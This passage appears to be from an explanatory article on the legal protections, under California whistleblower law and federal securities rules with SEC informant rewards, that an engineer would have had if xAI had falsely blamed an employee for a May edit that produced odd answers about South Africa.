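Suppose an executive had requested the May edit and xAI had knowingly blamed an engineer. The engineer could have told California's attorney general that the company was deceiving consumers, and the state's general whistleblower law would probably have forbidden retaliation. Since SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, an engineer in that position has also had the federal protection given to employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. The SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects when its penalties exceed $1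 million. However, the false statement would have to matter to investors, and one about a few hours of strange answers on South Africa probably wouldn't.
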